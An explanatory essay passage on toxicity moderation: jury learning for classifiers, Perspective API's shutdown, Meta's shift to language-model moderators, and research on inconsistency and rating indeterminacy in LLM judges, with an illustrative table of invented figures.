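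The results also show that groups are only a rough guide to opinions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Information about annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and information about the individuals reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from differences within groups, which the example of groups A and B simplifies. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a similar point about slurs reclaimed by the people they once insulted. Attitudes towards these slurs vary within communities, so sorting annotators into insiders and outsiders doesn't settle how to label the words.

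The main objection to jury learning is that somebody has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues admit that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. It seems fair to give most of the seats to the people a comment insults, but a jury of believers might call any criticism of their religion toxic. Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms could hide behind the jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. The jurors never see or discuss the comment, and they can't object to the opinions the software attributes to them.

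They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries. This seems to be the strongest argument for the method, because every toxicity classifier already has a jury in effect, the annotators whose labels it was trained on, and most users don't know who they are.

### Language models as moderators

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It was used for much more than moderating comments. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their chatbots' output and remove toxic text from training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Its annotators' judgements therefore helped shape language models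 that are now replacing it.

These models have the advantage that a moderator can give them a community's own rules in plain language, so a forum for drag performers and a forum for schoolchildren no longer need to use the same definition of toxicity. But a model still has to interpret the rules, and it learned to do so from other people's text and ratings.

Meta aims to have language models do more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. They said the systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).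 Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some languages or communities get worse service. The 13% also depends on what Meta counts as a mistake, which requires a correct decision for each post. That decision is easy enough to define for spam or an explicit threat. For a disputed joke, it is one more human judgement, and a system could score well by consistently agreeing with whoever made it. Separate figures for clear and disputed posts, and for each language, would be much more informative.

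*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate-speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 35.7% of them fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

### Comments with more than one defensible rating

Companies also use language models as judges to rate the output of other AI systems in place of human annotators. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that these judges often give the same text different scores when they rate it again. This inconsistency resembles careless labelling, and averaging several runs should reduce it, but averaging won't remove a bias that the model shows in every run.

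Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a single careful person may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, because the context is missing or the instructions don't fully define the word. They call this rating indeterminacy. It complicates the comparison because most rating tasks make people pick one answer, and people and models may pick differently even when both would rate the same answers as reasonable.

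Suppose people and two models rate the same comment twice. The first time they can give only one answer, and the second time they can tick every answer they find reasonable. The numbers are invented.

| | Pick "toxic" when allowed one answer | Tick "toxic" when allowed both |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 70% |
| Model 1 | 40% | 45% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 70% |

In the usual comparison, Model 1 agrees perfectly with people and Model 2 looks poor. But if a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this comment using either people's ratings or Model 2's, and leave it up using Model 1's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the second column can't be worked out from the first unless the task tells raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

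In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual comparison could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. On a toxicity task, the model that made decisions most like people's came second from last in the usual ranking. These results depend partly on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets recorded only one answer per person, so the researchers simulated the others, using a range of values based on how the models behaved. The experiments therefore show that the usual ranking can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

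The remedies take little effort. A developer can add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it, or let annotators tick more than one answer. If the ratings already exist, the developer can collect both kinds of answer for about 100 items, which was enough in the experiments to correct most of the problem.

Letting people tick both answers would also help to separate vague cases from contested ones, which a simple vote can't do. Two comments may each split annotators evenly when they have to choose one answer. If most people tick both answers for the first comment, it is a borderline case, and where exactly the line is drawn matters little. If half tick only "toxic" for the second and half tick only "not toxic", and they give the same answers a month later, the comment is contested, and the split isn't due to doubt or carelessness. Hardly anyone would press a "maybe" button for that comment,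 and the platform would have to decide whose objection is enough to take it down.
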